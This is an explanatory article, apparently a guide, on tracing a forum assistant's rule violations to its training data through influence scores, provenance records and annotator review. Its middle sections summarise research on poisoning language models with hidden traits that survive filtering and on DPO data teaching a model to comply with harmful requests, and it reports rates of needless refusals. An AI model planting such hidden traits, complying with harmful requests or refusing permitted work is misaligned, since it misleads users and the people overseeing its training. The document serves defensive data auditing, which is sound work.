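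Methods that don't use a validation set still judge labels against some standard. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025) includes two such methods for preference data. One trains several reward models on the dataset and treats the pairs with the smallest reward gap between preferred and rejected responses as mislabeled, so the standard comes from the majority of the dataset. The other has a group of publicly available reward models vote, so the standard comes from preferences those models learned elsewhere. Neither method would take into account that this forum forbids doses and allows leaflets.

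### Correcting the labeler

If many errors come from one volunteer's habits, it may be better to correct the habit than each label. Min and colleagues tried this in a simulation with an expert, Alice, and a non-expert, Bob. Both judged responses by a weighted sum of ratings for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Alice gave most weight to correctness and a negative weight to verbosity. Bob had five sets of weights in separate runs, all of which rewarded verbosity.

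Bob labeled 8,218 pairs and Alice labeled 432. The researchers trained a reward model on Bob's pairs and scored each one by its influence on the model's loss on Alice's pairs. They split Bob's pairs at the median score and trained a linear classifier on the four ratings to distinguish the harmful half from the helpful half. They then replaced Bob's weights for the ratings with the classifier's. His agreement with Alice rose by 15.8 percentage points from about 73%, and the reward model's accuracy rose by 2.2 points. Fifty of Alice's pairs were enough to produce useful corrections.

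Real volunteers don't apply fixed weights, and they may disagree about how correct or wordy a response is, whereas Alice and Bob agreed by design. The forum could still use a simpler version, in which a moderator reads one volunteer's 20 highest-scoring and 20 lowest-scoring pairs side by side and looks for a difference. If the volunteer chose a sympathetic answer that contains a dose in most of the high-scoring pairs, they probably need a clearer instruction about what to do when kindness and the rule conflict.

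### What the moderators could find in 200 reviews

Suppose 120 of the forum's 4,000 examples (3%) are mislabeled, and the moderators have time to read 200. Precision is the share of those 200 that are mislabeled. Recall is the share of the 120 mislabeled examples that the moderators find. The table applies the results above to this budget.

| How the 200 are chosen | Mislabeled examples found | Precision | Recall |
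|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 6 | 3% | 5% |
| 2.2 times as good as random | 13 | 7% | 11% |
| 3.6 times as good as random | 22 | 11% | 18% |
| By a score with an AUC of 0.8 | 36 | 18% | 30% |
| By a perfect score | 120 | 60% | 100% |

The row for an AUC of 0.8 assumes that the scores of correct and mislabeled examples follow bell curves of equal width. The 3.6 may be too high for the forum, since it comes from the top 100 of 15,000 pairs and the forum would read much further down its list. The 2.2 comes from the top 5.3%, which is close to the forum's 5%.

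A realistic ranking would therefore find perhaps 13 to 36 errors and miss at least 84. Finding most of the errors takes far more reading. To catch 80% of the planted length errors, Min and colleagues' method also had to flag 33.6% of the correct pairs. At that rate, the forum's moderators would have to read about 1,400 examples to find 96 errors. At the method's rate for sycophancy errors, they would have to read about 2,080, more than half the dataset.

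Narrowing the search can help as much as a better score. If 1,000 of the examples concern doses and contain 60 of the 120 errors, the error rate among them is 6%, and even a random sample of 200 of them would contain about 12 errors.

After the review, the moderators will know their precision, but they can't calculate recall without an estimate of the total number of errors. If they find 22, their recall is 18% when the dataset has 120 errors, but only 4% when 13% of the examples are mislabeled, as in the random sample for length. To estimate that total, they could reserve 50 of the 200 reviews for randomly chosen examples. At an error rate of 3%, those 50 would contain one or two errors on average, and none about one time in five. At 13%, they would contain six or seven, so the sample is large enough to reveal a serious problem. The moderators should mix these examples into the list and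 hide the recorded preferences, because people who know an example was flagged by its score may be quicker to call it wrong.

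## Tracing violations to synthetic examples

Errors in machine-written data are rarely isolated, whereas a tired volunteer's mislabeled pair may be the only error of its kind. The forum's chatbot wrote several hundred answers about side effects from a few instructions, so whatever led it to mention a starting dose in one answer probably affected many others. The moderators should therefore identify where the bad examples came from, as well as which ones are bad.

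### Why faults come in families

Suppose the developer generated 200 answers with each of three instructions, and the third instruction asked for "practical details". If 30% of the answers from the third instruction mention a starting dose, that instruction produced 60 faulty examples. Rewriting it and generating its 200 answers again would replace all 60, including any that the moderators never found.

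Sorting the examples by source also makes such faults easy to detect. Ten random answers from the third instruction would have a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of including at least one with a dose. If 3% of all examples were faulty and the faults were scattered at random, ten random examples would have only a 26% chance of including a faulty one.

A grading model can create a family of faults even when the answers come from many writers. Suppose the developer collects four candidate answers to each question and has a model pick the best. Only 10% of the candidates contain a dose, but the rubric rewards specific information, so the grader picks an answer with a dose whenever there is one. The share of preferred responses with a dose is then:

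1 − 0.9⁴ = 34%

The grader more than tripled the rate of a fault that the writers introduced. Replacing one writer would help only a little, because the grader, using the same rubric, would still select examples containing doses from the others.

*LLM See, LLM Do* (2024) found that models trained on synthetic data can also pick up broader habits from the model that wrote it, without anyone intending this. It tracked these habits with more than 26 metrics of style, social bias, toxicity and calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy). These habits may be hard to see in any single answer.

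### How OLMo 2 learned to comply

The responses in OLMo 2's preference data came from 20 language models, and GPT-4o graded them with a rubric. For each prompt, the highest-scoring response became the preferred one, and one of the others was randomly chosen as the rejected one. Nobody planted harmful examples among the 378,341 pairs, so the dataset provides a more realistic test than most.

Xiao and Aranguri found the fault while looking for any changes that DPO had caused. They randomly sampled real user prompts and training pairs, compared the change in the model's answer to each prompt with the preference in each pair, and grouped the results by similarity. Some groups showed harmless changes, such as about six times as much bold type and longer replies to greetings. Another group contained harmful requests that the model had started to answer, some with a formatting instruction attached.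 Xiao and Aranguri don't claim that grouping alone would have identified the formatting instruction as the trigger.

To measure the behavior, the researchers collected 120 real prompts that combined a harmful request with a formatting instruction and sampled 100 answers to each. GPT-5-mini rated the answers, and a person who labeled 500 of them agreed with its ratings on 90.6% of those. For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the harmful response rate was close to zero before DPO and 7.63% after it. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the rate reached 25% after DPO.

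They then ranked the pairs by activation differences. In all five of the highest-ranked pairs, the preferred response complied with a crude, explicit or mocking request, while in all five of the lowest-ranked pairs it was a refusal. In one of the top pairs, GPT-4o had favored a poem mocking a public figure's appearance, and in one of the bottom pairs it had favored a refusal to write a sarcastic critique of a children's TV show. GPT-4o's grading was evidently inconsistent about when a refusal is the better answer.

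### Removing and switching the pairs

Xiao and Aranguri tested three rankings by removing the highest-ranked pairs or switching their preferred and rejected responses, then repeating DPO from the same starting model. As controls, they removed or switched the same number of random pairs. The table shows the harmful response rate after each change, compared with 7.63% for the original data.

| Change | Activation differences | Gradient similarity (LESS) | Judge model | Random pairs |
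|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove 3,000 | 5.13% | 3.75% | 3.48% | 6.78% |
| Remove 12,000 | 3.30% | 3.10% | 3.90% | 8.18% |
| Remove 30,000 | 2.86% | 5.78% | 3.61% | 6.67% |
| Switch 3,000 | 6.38% | 6.71% | 6.89% | 7.68% |
| Switch 12,000 | 6.33% | 2.57% | 4.63% | 5.16% |
| Switch 30,000 | 1.66% | 2.51% | 3.73% | 4.96% |

Activation differences gave the lowest rates at 30,000 pairs, where removing the pairs reduced the rate by 63% and switching them reduced it by 78%. Gradient similarity did better than activation differences at 3,000 removals but much worse at 30,000. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that gradients measure the model's sensitivity to individual examples, which becomes noisy as the examples get less like the violation, while similarity between activations remains informative further down the ranking. They didn't test this explanation, and it doesn't account for gradient similarity's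 good result when they switched 30,000 pairs from the same ranking.

Removing random pairs should barely affect the behavior, yet the rates after the three random removals range from 6.67% to 8.18%, which gives a rough idea of how much the rate can vary between training runs. The paper's confidence intervals, mostly within half a point either way, cover only variation among the test prompts. So the 1.4-point lead of gradient similarity at 3,000 removals could be chance, while its 2.9-point deficit at 30,000 is harder to explain by chance.

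Switching 30,000 random pairs, however, lowered the rate by 2.67 points, to 4.96%. Targeted switching lowered it by 5.97 points, so almost half of that improvement might have come from switching any 30,000 pairs.

One likely reason is that random switching weakens everything the model learns from DPO. The 30,000 switched pairs are 7.9% of the data, and each offsets a pair that remains correct, so the overall training signal falls by about 16%. Two of the three general benchmarks fit this explanation. DPO raised the model's score on a math test from 53.8% to 72.5%, but with random switching the score was 68.5%. DPO also lowered the rate of needless refusals of safe requests from 14.4% to 6.8%, but with random switching the rate was 10.8%. The third benchmark, which tests instruction following, showed no such loss.

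Targeted switching had almost the same side effects, with a math score of 68.2% and a needless refusal rate of 11.2%. The side effects seem to depend much more on how many labels change than on which ones. Removing 30,000 targeted pairs barely changed the math and instruction-following scores, but needless refusals rose to 9.2%, compared with 8.8% after random removal. On the forum, a needless refusal would be the assistant declining to quote a package leaflet, so the moderators should test permitted requests as well as forbidden ones.

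Switching pairs also depends more on an accurate ranking than removing them does. If the moderators remove a sound pair, the model loses one good example, but if they switch it, the model trains on a bad example instead. The OLMo 2 scores form a bell curve centered near zero, with no gap between suspicious pairs and ordinary ones, so the top 30,000 probably include many sound pairs. The forum's data is small enough that the moderators can read every pair before switching it.

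All of these results concern one harmful behavior in one model family. Xiao and Aranguri chose OLMo because they needed the training data and intermediate versions to retrain the model, and they knew of no other recent, competitive open family that provided both. In OLMo 3, their sorting method found a different problem, harmful role-play. DPO had increased its rate from 39.3% to 70.0% on the prompts they tested. That comparison shows that DPO as a whole made the problem worse, but not which pairs were responsible.

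### Tracing the fault to source models

The developers had recorded which model wrote each response, so Xiao and Aranguri could also examine which models contributed most to the fault. For each of the 20 models, they calculated the share of its preferred responses that appeared in the top 3,000 of a ranking. If the source made no difference, this share would be about 0.79% for every model (3,000 / 378,341). They then removed all pairs with a response from any of the four most over-represented models and repeated DPO.

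The best result came from a variant of activation differences that scores each pair by its similarity to the closest of the 150 violations instead of to their average. Dropping the four models it identified lowered the harmful response rate to 1.17%, the lowest in the study, without lowering the math score. The table compares the four rankings, and its middle column gives the total number of preferred responses from the dropped models. The number of removed pairs is higher, because dropping a model also removed pairs in which only the rejected response came from it.

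| Ranking | Models dropped | Minimum pairs removed | Harmful response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest violation | InternLM-2.5-20B, InternLM-2.5-7B, Gemma-2-27B, GPT-4o | 92,622 | 1.17% |
| Average violation | InternLM-2.5-20B, InternLM-2.5-7B, Gemma-2-27B, Gemma-2-9B | 99,004 | 2.33% |
| Judge model | Yi-6B-Chat, Tulu-2-7B, Mistral-7B-Instruct, MPT-7B-8K-Chat | 32,099 | 3.03% |
| Gradient similarity (LESS) | InternLM-2.5-1.8B, InternLM-2.5-7B, Yi-6B-Chat, Yi-34B-Chat | 49,159 | 3.28% |

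This striking result is weaker evidence about the four models than it looks. Dropping them removed at least a quarter of the data, more than three times as many pairs as the largest random removal. No control dropped four random models, so some of the improvement may have come from training on fewer pairs.

The over-representation was also modest. InternLM-2.5-20B had the largest share of its preferred responses in the top 3,000 of the closest-violation ranking, at 1.44%, or 1.8 times the expected share. The judge model's list shares no models with either activation list, yet dropping the four models on it also cut the rate by more than half.

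If removing such different groups of writers helps, the problem may be something they share. The same grader judged all 378,341 pairs, and a rubric that gives credit for following instructions could favor a response that obeys a word limit over a refusal, whoever wrote them. Xiao and Aranguri didn't test this, for example by regrading the responses with a different rubric. The forum could sensibly try that before giving up a generator, since regrading keeps all the text and changes only which responses are preferred.

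### When the examples look harmless

In the OLMo 2 case, a reader can see what's wrong with the top-ranked pairs. But some traits pass from a "teacher" model to a "student" model trained on examples the teacher wrote, even though nobody can see the trait in those examples.

*Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a 2026 paper in *Nature*, demonstrated this with number sequences. The researchers gave a teacher model a trait, such as a preference for owls, had it write only numbers, and fine-tuned a student model on them. According to Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, the student named owls as its favorite animal more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students of a neutral teacher. This effect, called subliminal learning, typically requires the teacher and student to have the same underlying model.

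Scientific American reported that Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspects the filtering missed some meaningful references to the trait. Alex Cloud, one of the researchers, replied that even the model that generated the numbers does no better than chance at identifying which ones are associated with the trait. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) traces the effect to a single steering vector, a direction added to the model's activations.

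A forum wouldn't train its assistant on number sequences, but Draganov, Dur and colleagues got a similar effect with ordinary instructions in *Phantom Transfer* (2026). They used Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 instructions such as "Explain what an API is." In the system prompt, they told the teacher to love a target (Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom), and in the user prompt, they told it to answer concisely. They left out the system prompt to make clean data for comparison.

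The researchers filtered the teacher's answers twice. First they discarded any that matched one of about 100 text patterns for the target, such as "Parliament" for the United Kingdom. Then GPT-5.1-mini, given a description of the method, rated each remaining answer three times for positive sentiment toward the target, and they discarded the answer if any rating was above zero. The surviving answers seem to express no opinion. For example, the full answer about the API is "A software intermediary."

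Students trained on these answers still acquired the preference. The researchers asked each student 50 versions of "Name your favourite ____" and counted how often it named the target. Students trained on clean data almost never named it. The table shows the results for GPT-4.1 trained on answers from Gemma 3, a model from a different company. The second column is a control in which the researchers removed a random 10% of the examples. The informed judge knew the target and how the method worked. In the last column, another model reworded every answer.

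| Target | Random 10% removed | Informed judge's picks removed | Share the judge flagged | Every answer paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 1.4% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 2.3% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 2.8% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 5.8% | 44% |

The judge flagged few answers partly because the same model had already screened them. More importantly, the preference also survived the second screening. Draganov and colleagues tried 11 defenses, and none reliably stopped it. They even trained a classifier on examples from the poisoned datasets. It identified the correct dataset out of five only about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and filtering with it stopped only the preference for Stalin. Paraphrasing noticeably reduced the effect in some cases, although Draganov and colleagues call the reductions marginal.

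This makes it harder for a forum to clean its data by deleting bad examples. Even if a filter removed every synthetic answer that contains a dose, a model trained on the rest might still be somewhat inclined to give doses. But the experiment doesn't show that this would happen. The teacher was explicitly instructed to love something, its answers usually made up the whole training set, and the trait was a fondness for a public figure, country or religion, not a way of answering medical questions. The researchers also didn't test whether human readers could find patterns that the judge missed.

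The effect depended on the percentage of poisoned examples, not their number, so 2,000 among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000. It was also stronger when the prompts were open-ended. With 5,000 examples, a preference for Catholicism appeared in more than 50% of answers when the prompts allowed many responses, but in fewer than 20% when they allowed a moderate range. The forum's synthetic answers are a minority of its data, which is reassuring, but questions about living with an illness are open-ended, and the chatbot has a lot of freedom in how it answers them.

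A teacher model can also pass on traits that nobody planted. In *Open Distillation of Hereditary Traits*, Conmy used Gemma 3 27B as a teacher because it already expressed negative emotion at a high rate. The student can acquire this trait even after filtering removes the examples that obviously display it. *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* discusses several possible explanations from work on Google's Gemini models. One is that training favors the kind of assistant that fits all the examples, along with that assistant's other usual traits. Removing the obvious examples would then change little, because the rest still fit the same kind of assistant.

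A student model doesn't always inherit its teacher's habits, though. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) taught student models financial reasoning with DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese model that they found to be heavily censored on questions sensitive in China. The students got better at finance but were no more censored than the American model they started from. The training examples were about finance, far from the topics on which the teacher was censored. The forum's chatbot, by contrast, wrote about side effects, where its habits with doses are relevant.

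### What researchers could still identify

In *GhostBusters* (November 2026), Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda used the Phantom Transfer data to test whether attribution can find a trait that isn't visible in the examples. They point out that a judge model may be enough when the behavior is obvious from the text, but they expect tracing to be much harder when the signal is subtle and spread across the dataset. Their method for this harder case, GradDiff, identifies the trait without needing a description of it beforehand.

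The figures below come from Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), a summary written by a language model, so they deserve some caution. The researchers had 4,000 poisoned answers, each paired with a clean answer, and used Gemma 3 12B as both teacher and student. GradDiff's labels for the four datasets were British spelling, devotional language, US politics and Soviet history. None of these names the target, but an investigator could get a good idea of it from each label. A version based on activations produced labels less clearly connected to the targets.

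The researchers also tested how well different methods find the most important examples once the trait is known. They replaced 1% of the poisoned answers, about 40, with clean counterparts and retrained the student. The student originally named the target 63% of the time.

| How they chose the 1% | Rate after replacement |
|---|---|
| SwapMagic | 31% |
| MAGIC | 37% |
| Judge model | 54% |
| At random | 61% |

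SwapMagic is the paper's adaptation of MAGIC. Both halved or nearly halved the rate, so these roughly 40 answers had an effect far out of proportion to their number, even though nothing in their text identifies them. The judge model, which uses only the text, did little better than chance at this size.

Replacing answers generally worked better than deleting them. Replacing randomly chosen answers also helped, so some of the benefit comes from the clean data itself. A forum would have to make its own clean answers, for example by having a second chatbot answer the same questions and checking that it doesn't share the first one's habit.

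The researchers consider Phantom Transfer an unusually favorable test because the effect of a change on the training run is easier to estimate there than normal. Even so, the methods were slow and expensive, and preliminary attempts in more realistic settings failed. They are not yet a dependable way for a community to find a hidden trait in its own data.

Questioning the finished model can reveal a problem without revealing its source. In *Phantom Transfer*, a judge model that read the students' answers to questions such as "What's your favourite thing?" flagged something odd in 100% of the tests of models with a hidden preference for Reagan, but also in 30% of the tests of clean models. An automated auditing tool barely distinguished the two groups. Both approaches had trouble when the preference appeared only after a particular cue in the prompt. The forum has an easier task because its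 moderators already know which behavior to test for.

### What to record for each synthetic example

If the text of an example can't reveal its faults, a record of where it came from may be the only lead. Draganov and colleagues recommend combining these provenance records with checks on the whole dataset and audits of the trained model. The *Nature* researchers similarly say in Live Science that safety evaluations may need to examine the origins of models and training data as well as behavior.

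The OLMo 2 developers' records made it possible to compare 20 writers, but a forum needs more detail than the writer's name. The table lists fields that would have helped in the cases above.

| Field | What it lets the forum do |
|---|---|
| Identifier and exact text used in training | Match each score to the right version of the example |
| Generator's name, version and date | Group the answers from one model, even if the provider later changes it under the same name |
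| Generator's underlying model, if known | Check whether it shares a base model with the assistant |
| Full instructions, including the system prompt and any sample answers | Find every answer affected by one badly worded line |
| Sampling settings and batch number | Repeat a batch, or isolate one that went wrong |
| Origin and topic of the question | Distinguish a faulty source from a risky topic |
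| All candidate responses, with the writer of each | Choose again, or swap in a different answer |
| Grader's name and version, rubric, scores and reasons | Find every choice that a faulty criterion affected |
| Filters, rewording and human edits | See what someone has already removed or changed |
| Version of the community rule | Find examples that predate a change to the rule |
| Reviewer and decision, or "none" | Find answers that no member has read |

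For a preference pair, the forum should record who wrote each response, since the rejected response can be a refusal from one model while the preferred response came from another. It is also useful to keep the unchosen candidates. If the rubric turns out to be at fault, the developer can regrade the old candidates instead of generating thousands of new ones.

With these records, she can repeat the source comparison on a small scale. Suppose 34 of the top 100 examples in an attribution ranking came from the instruction that asked for practical details. That instruction produced 200 of the 4,000 examples, or 5%, so only about five would be in the top 100 if the source made no difference. Before blaming the instruction, she should check the topics. If it mostly produced answers about painkillers, they might rank high because of their subject, and she should compare them with the volunteers'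 answers about painkillers.

The moderators can then read 20 random answers from that instruction, rather than the highest-ranked ones, which would make almost any source look bad. If six of the 20 mention a starting dose, the instruction probably needs rewriting. If none do, the high scores might still reflect something the moderators can't see. In that case, they can ask the developer to replace the whole batch with answers from another source and train again.

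Communities that start from someone else's dataset may have no records. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues study whether one can identify a student's teacher from the student's outputs, given a limited list of candidates. Even a correct answer wouldn't recover the instruction or the rubric, which are the parts a forum can most easily fix.

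## Tracing violations to conflicting examples

After the moderators correct the mislabeled examples and replace the faulty synthetic ones, the assistant may still suggest doses because some valid examples conflict with each other. For example, one demonstration quotes a package leaflet and another declines to name a usual dose, and the moderators would defend both.

### Large scores that cancel

The contrastive target is 2 for the violation in which the assistant suggested two tablets. Suppose the demonstration that gives a dose scores +0.9 for this target and the one that declines scores −0.8. Suppose also that the developer has divided both scores by the number of training examples, so that deleting an example subtracts its score from the target.

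| Change to the training data | Predicted target | Violating answer compared with compliant one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 7.4 times as probable |
| Delete the answer that gives a dose | 1.1 | 3.0 times |
| Delete the answer that declines | 2.8 | 16.4 times |
| Delete both | 1.9 | 6.7 times |

The pair's net score is +0.1, but deleting just one of the two has an effect eight or nine times as large, so the net score understates their importance. A single demonstration among 4,000 would rarely matter this much, but the same arithmetic applies to two groups of similar examples.

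Examples whose scores have opposite signs don't necessarily conflict. At a minimum of the average loss, the gradients of all the examples add up to zero, and so do their scores for any target. Every violation therefore has examples with positive and negative scores, and most of them are unrelated. Conflicting examples must also have similar prompts. The developer can group the examples by prompt and compare each group's net score with the sum of the scores' absolute values, which here are 0.1 and 1.7. A group is worth reading if its net score is small but the sum of absolute values is large.

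Averaging can hide a conflict. The score for a whole query set usually combines many questions and many layers of the model, and *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (Vitel and Chhabra, 2025) points out that opposing contributions can cancel across both. The paper tests a voting system instead. For each question and layer, the most harmful training example gets k votes, the next gets k − 1, and so on down to zero. An example that helps on a question gets no votes for it but loses none. On standard language tasks with planted noise, voting and a similar ranking method often led to better models than averaging did. Both methods count only questions that the model answers correctly, which would exclude all of the forum's violations, so the developer would have to drop that condition.

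Large opposite scores may also be partly an artifact. *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (2022) argues that a model's later layers exaggerate influence, because examples can have large gradients there that nearly cancel and leave the weights almost unchanged. It recommends scoring with the first layer. Vitel and Chhabra found that this kind of cancellation did not reliably predict which layers identify bad examples, and that middle layers worked better. Since researchers disagree, the developer should take large opposite scores as a reason to read the examples, but rely on retraining for proof.

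### Where conflicts come from

Some examples conflict because the rules they illustrate conflict. The forum might also have a rule that the assistant should answer direct questions directly, because members are tired of hearing "ask your doctor". A volunteer illustrating that rule would write a response that gives the figure, while one illustrating the dose rule would write a response that declines to give it. If the developer has recorded which rule each example illustrates, the conflicting examples will have different rule numbers.

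In other cases, members read one rule differently. Some think "suggest a dose" covers quoting a leaflet and others don't. The same person can also write examples that follow both readings. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined PRISM, a public collection of people's ratings of AI responses. The median annotator gave scores at least 15 points apart in more than half of the pairs of similar prompts they had rated, and in about a third of the pairs in a second dataset. Some of this variation isn't inconsistency, because similar prompts sometimes deserve different scores. The developer should still check who wrote the conflicting examples before telling the forum that its members are split into two groups.

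Demonstrations may also conflict with a rule because the rule has changed. If the forum allowed answers to give usual starting doses until last spring, the older demonstrations were correct when volunteers wrote them. A reader can tell this from their dates, but not from their text or scores.

Finally, a developer who is short of data may pool examples from several communities with different rules. For example, another patient forum might let its assistant repeat the doses that members report taking, so its demonstrations would contradict this forum's on nearly identical questions.

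### NORMVIO and judgments that depend on the community

The best evidence on pooled rules is NORMVIO, a dataset that Park and colleagues built from Reddit. They collected moderators' replies to removed comments and kept those that cited a rule by number or repeated its exact text. They then recovered the removed comments from an archive and matched each with up to two comments that moderators had left up on the same post. The dataset has 52,012 comments, of which 20,137 broke a rule. Park and colleagues report 3,234 communities with 24,916 rules between them. *CPL-NoViD* (He, May and Lerman, 2024) reports only 2,310 communities in the same conversations, perhaps because the larger figure also includes removed comments whose text Park and colleagues couldn't recover.

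Park and colleagues trained classifiers to detect nine types of violation, with and without the name of the community in front of the comment. Adding the name improved detection for every type. For incivility, it raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 8 points.

The errors corrected by including the community's name help explain why. The harassment classifier without the name wrongly flagged 154 comments that the classifier with the name got right, and 106 of these violated incivility rules. One came from a gaming community, where one member called another a "stupid idiot". None of that community's eight rules is specifically about harassment, so its moderators remove such comments under "Be civil and respectful". In a community with a separate harassment rule, the same comment could have a different label. A model trained on both communities without their names would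 receive conflicting labels for the same kind of comment, even though both labels were correct.

These results concern which rule a comment breaks. They don't establish how often one community permits a comment that another removes, which is the kind of conflict the two patient forums would have. Park and colleagues found that communities vary widely in how they enforce incivility rules, so such conflicts are probably common, but nobody has traced one through a model trained on the pooled data.

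### Why a score can't distinguish an error from a minority view

Suppose a volunteer with kidney disease rejects an answer that says "just take your usual ibuprofen" because she considers it dosing advice that is dangerous for people with her condition. The other volunteers see nothing wrong with similar answers. Now suppose a tired volunteer rejected the same answer by clicking the wrong button. The two records would contain the same prompt, responses and preference, so they would have the same gradient and the same influence score, even with a more accurate attribution method.

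Both records disagree with the majority, but the majority is sometimes wrong. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) gives the example of coded language that only annotators from the targeted minority may recognize. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) warns that taking the majority label can systematically underrepresent minority annotators. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) goes further and describes differences in preference data as expressions of plural values rather than annotation errors. That is too generous as a general rule, because volunteers sometimes click the wrong button. *NUTMEG* (2025) takes a more useful approach, trying to reduce noise while keeping genuine disagreement.

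Tests with planted errors can't show whether a conflicting label is a mistake or a sincere judgment, because the researchers know in advance that every planted label is wrong. In *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions*, Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026) studied errors that fall mainly on one group. They relabeled 20% of the handwritten 9s in a dataset as 4s and scored every image by its influence on the model's mistakes. One threshold caught almost 90% of the changed labels and only 0.4% of the others. The scores would have been identical if annotators had sincerely read those images as 4s.

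The simulation of Alice and Bob in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* has the same difficulty. Bob's labels count as harmful only because his priorities differ from Alice's and the validation set is hers.

### Asking the annotator again

Researchers have had to go back to the people who wrote the labels to separate errors from sincere disagreement. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four annotators judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and explain each label in a sentence. At least a month later, the annotators reviewed all the explanations, including their own, without being told who wrote them. A label counted as an error if nobody who had given it still stood by their explanation. Of 878 labels, 129 were errors. The remaining labels still averaged 1.5 per item, and much of the disagreement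 was therefore sincere.

The researchers then tested how well various rankings found the 129 errors.

| Ranking | Average precision | Errors in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 14.7% | 15 |
| Three methods based on how the model learned each label | 17.7% to 22.8% | 18 to 24 |
| GPT-4, reading the explanations | 31.3% | 46 |
| Number of 100 crowdworkers who chose the label | 32.5% | 35 |
| Number of the four annotators who chose the label | 40.8% | 42 |
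| The other annotators' judgments of the explanations | 46.5% | 47 |

The methods that rely on the model's learning barely beat chance. But when they were used only to break ties in the four annotators' vote count, the best of them raised the count's average precision from 40.8% to 50.4%. The study didn't test influence functions, and its task is very different from applying a forum's rules, but its results suggest using scores to supplement people's judgments.

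Acting on even the best ranking could have silenced people who meant what they wrote. In 92 of the 153 cases where the annotator or their peers rejected an explanation for "neither", the peers rejected it but the original annotator stood by it. The forum should therefore first ask the volunteer whether she meant what she wrote. Her answer will distinguish a slip from a considered view, though the community still has to decide whether to adopt that view in its rule.

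### Whose labels get overwritten

Some methods skip this conversation and let influence scores change the labels. Kong, Shen and Huang (2022), in *Resolving Training Biases via Influence-based Data Relabeling*, score each training example by its effect on the loss over a small trusted validation set. They then change the labels of the most harmful examples and retrain. For two labels, they show that the predicted effects are related as follows:

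effect of flipping a label = effect of deleting the example / (1 − p)

Here p is the probability the model gives to the recorded label. If p is 0.8, flipping the label has five times the predicted effect of deleting the example. Flipping a volunteer's label removes her judgment from the training data and also adds the opposite one.

Kong and colleagues write that their goal is better performance "instead of finding their truth labels". In an experiment on two handwritten digits, they treated the data as clean, so few or no labels should have needed correcting. Flipping the 71 most harmful of the 11,684 labels still lowered the test loss from 0.0245 to 0.0207, while flipping 530 raised it to 0.0903. A flip can therefore improve the measured result even when the original label was right. In the main tests, the method had the lowest loss on nine of ten datasets, but these covered subjects such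 as tumors, news and advertising clicks, where people have less reason to disagree about the right label.

Banerjee and colleagues applied relabeling to subjective tasks. Their method, InfFeed, trains a model on most of the data, finds the training examples that most influence each remaining example, and replaces that example's label with the most common label among them. This changed about 5% of labels on average. For one model on a hate speech dataset, F1 rose from 0.622 to 0.653. The same two-stage training without relabeling reached 0.637, so the changed labels account for about half of the gain.

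The test labels came from the same datasets as the training labels, so a higher score means closer agreement with the usual labeling, not that the overwritten annotators were wrong. The published examples include changes in both directions. In one, a post with a slur for Mexican immigrants went from "hate speech" to "normal". Banerjee and colleagues present this as a correction, but the original annotator may have recognized the slur. They acknowledge that a mislabeled example can spread its error to others through the vote.

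Kong and colleagues' method puts at risk the labels of people who disagree with whoever wrote the validation set, while InfFeed does so for people who disagree with the labels of the most influential examples. As of December 2026, no published study appears to report influence scores or relabeling separately for each annotator.

*What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) comes closest. The researchers trained a reward model on each of 25 random subsets of the same data, each leaving out some users, and compared predictions for each preference pair with and without that pair in the training data. In one of their two datasets, the models did much worse on unseen pairs from people with at most a secondary education, and had to memorize those people's preferences instead. The researchers found no difference in English proficiency or topics between this group and the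 others. Almost everyone in the group had joined in a second recruitment wave designed to include more people with less education. A cleaning method that treats memorized labels as suspect would probably overwrite this group's preferences more often than others'.

The forum can check for this before accepting any changes. At InfFeed's rate, relabeling would change 200 of its 4,000 examples. Volunteers who wrote 10% of the data should have written about 20 of those. If they wrote 60, the moderators should go through the changes with them.

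### Choosing a remedy

Deleting one side of a conflict is the right remedy when a rule has changed, because the old examples follow a rule that no longer applies. In other conflicts, it discards good examples, and the effect depends on which side is deleted. In the table of predicted targets, deleting the answer that declines more than doubled the violation's probability relative to the compliant answer. Deleting the answer that gives a dose lowered the violation's probability, but could also teach the assistant to stop quoting leaflets.

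Adding the missing context to the prompt allows both sides' examples to stay in the training data. Suppose the small model with one weight has the labels 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1, where the 0s come from a forum that forbids doses and the 1s from one that allows them. It outputs 0.4 for everyone, which matches neither forum's labels. With a second weight that applies only to the second forum, it outputs 0 for the first forum and 1 for the second. The model then fits every example perfectly, so every gradient is zero and the opposing scores disappear.

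He et al. do something similar with NORMVIO. They give the model the community's name, the rule and the earlier comments in the conversation, then ask whether the last comment breaks the rule. This worked better than earlier methods, even on communities left out of training. Park et al. found that extra context helped less once the model had the full text of the rule, so the rule may be the most important thing to include. Adding context suits pooled data and questions whose answer depends on a missing detail, such as whether the member has the leaflet in front of her. The assistant must receive the same context when members use it, or its answers will again be guesses.

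Ranking the rules helps when two of them conflict. If the dose rule outranks the rule about direct answers, volunteers can rewrite the demonstrations that broke the dose rule to answer directly. The ranking should have a stated scope, because always putting the dose rule first could make the model refuse to quote leaflets when quoting is allowed. Ranking doesn't resolve disagreements among members about what the dose rule means.

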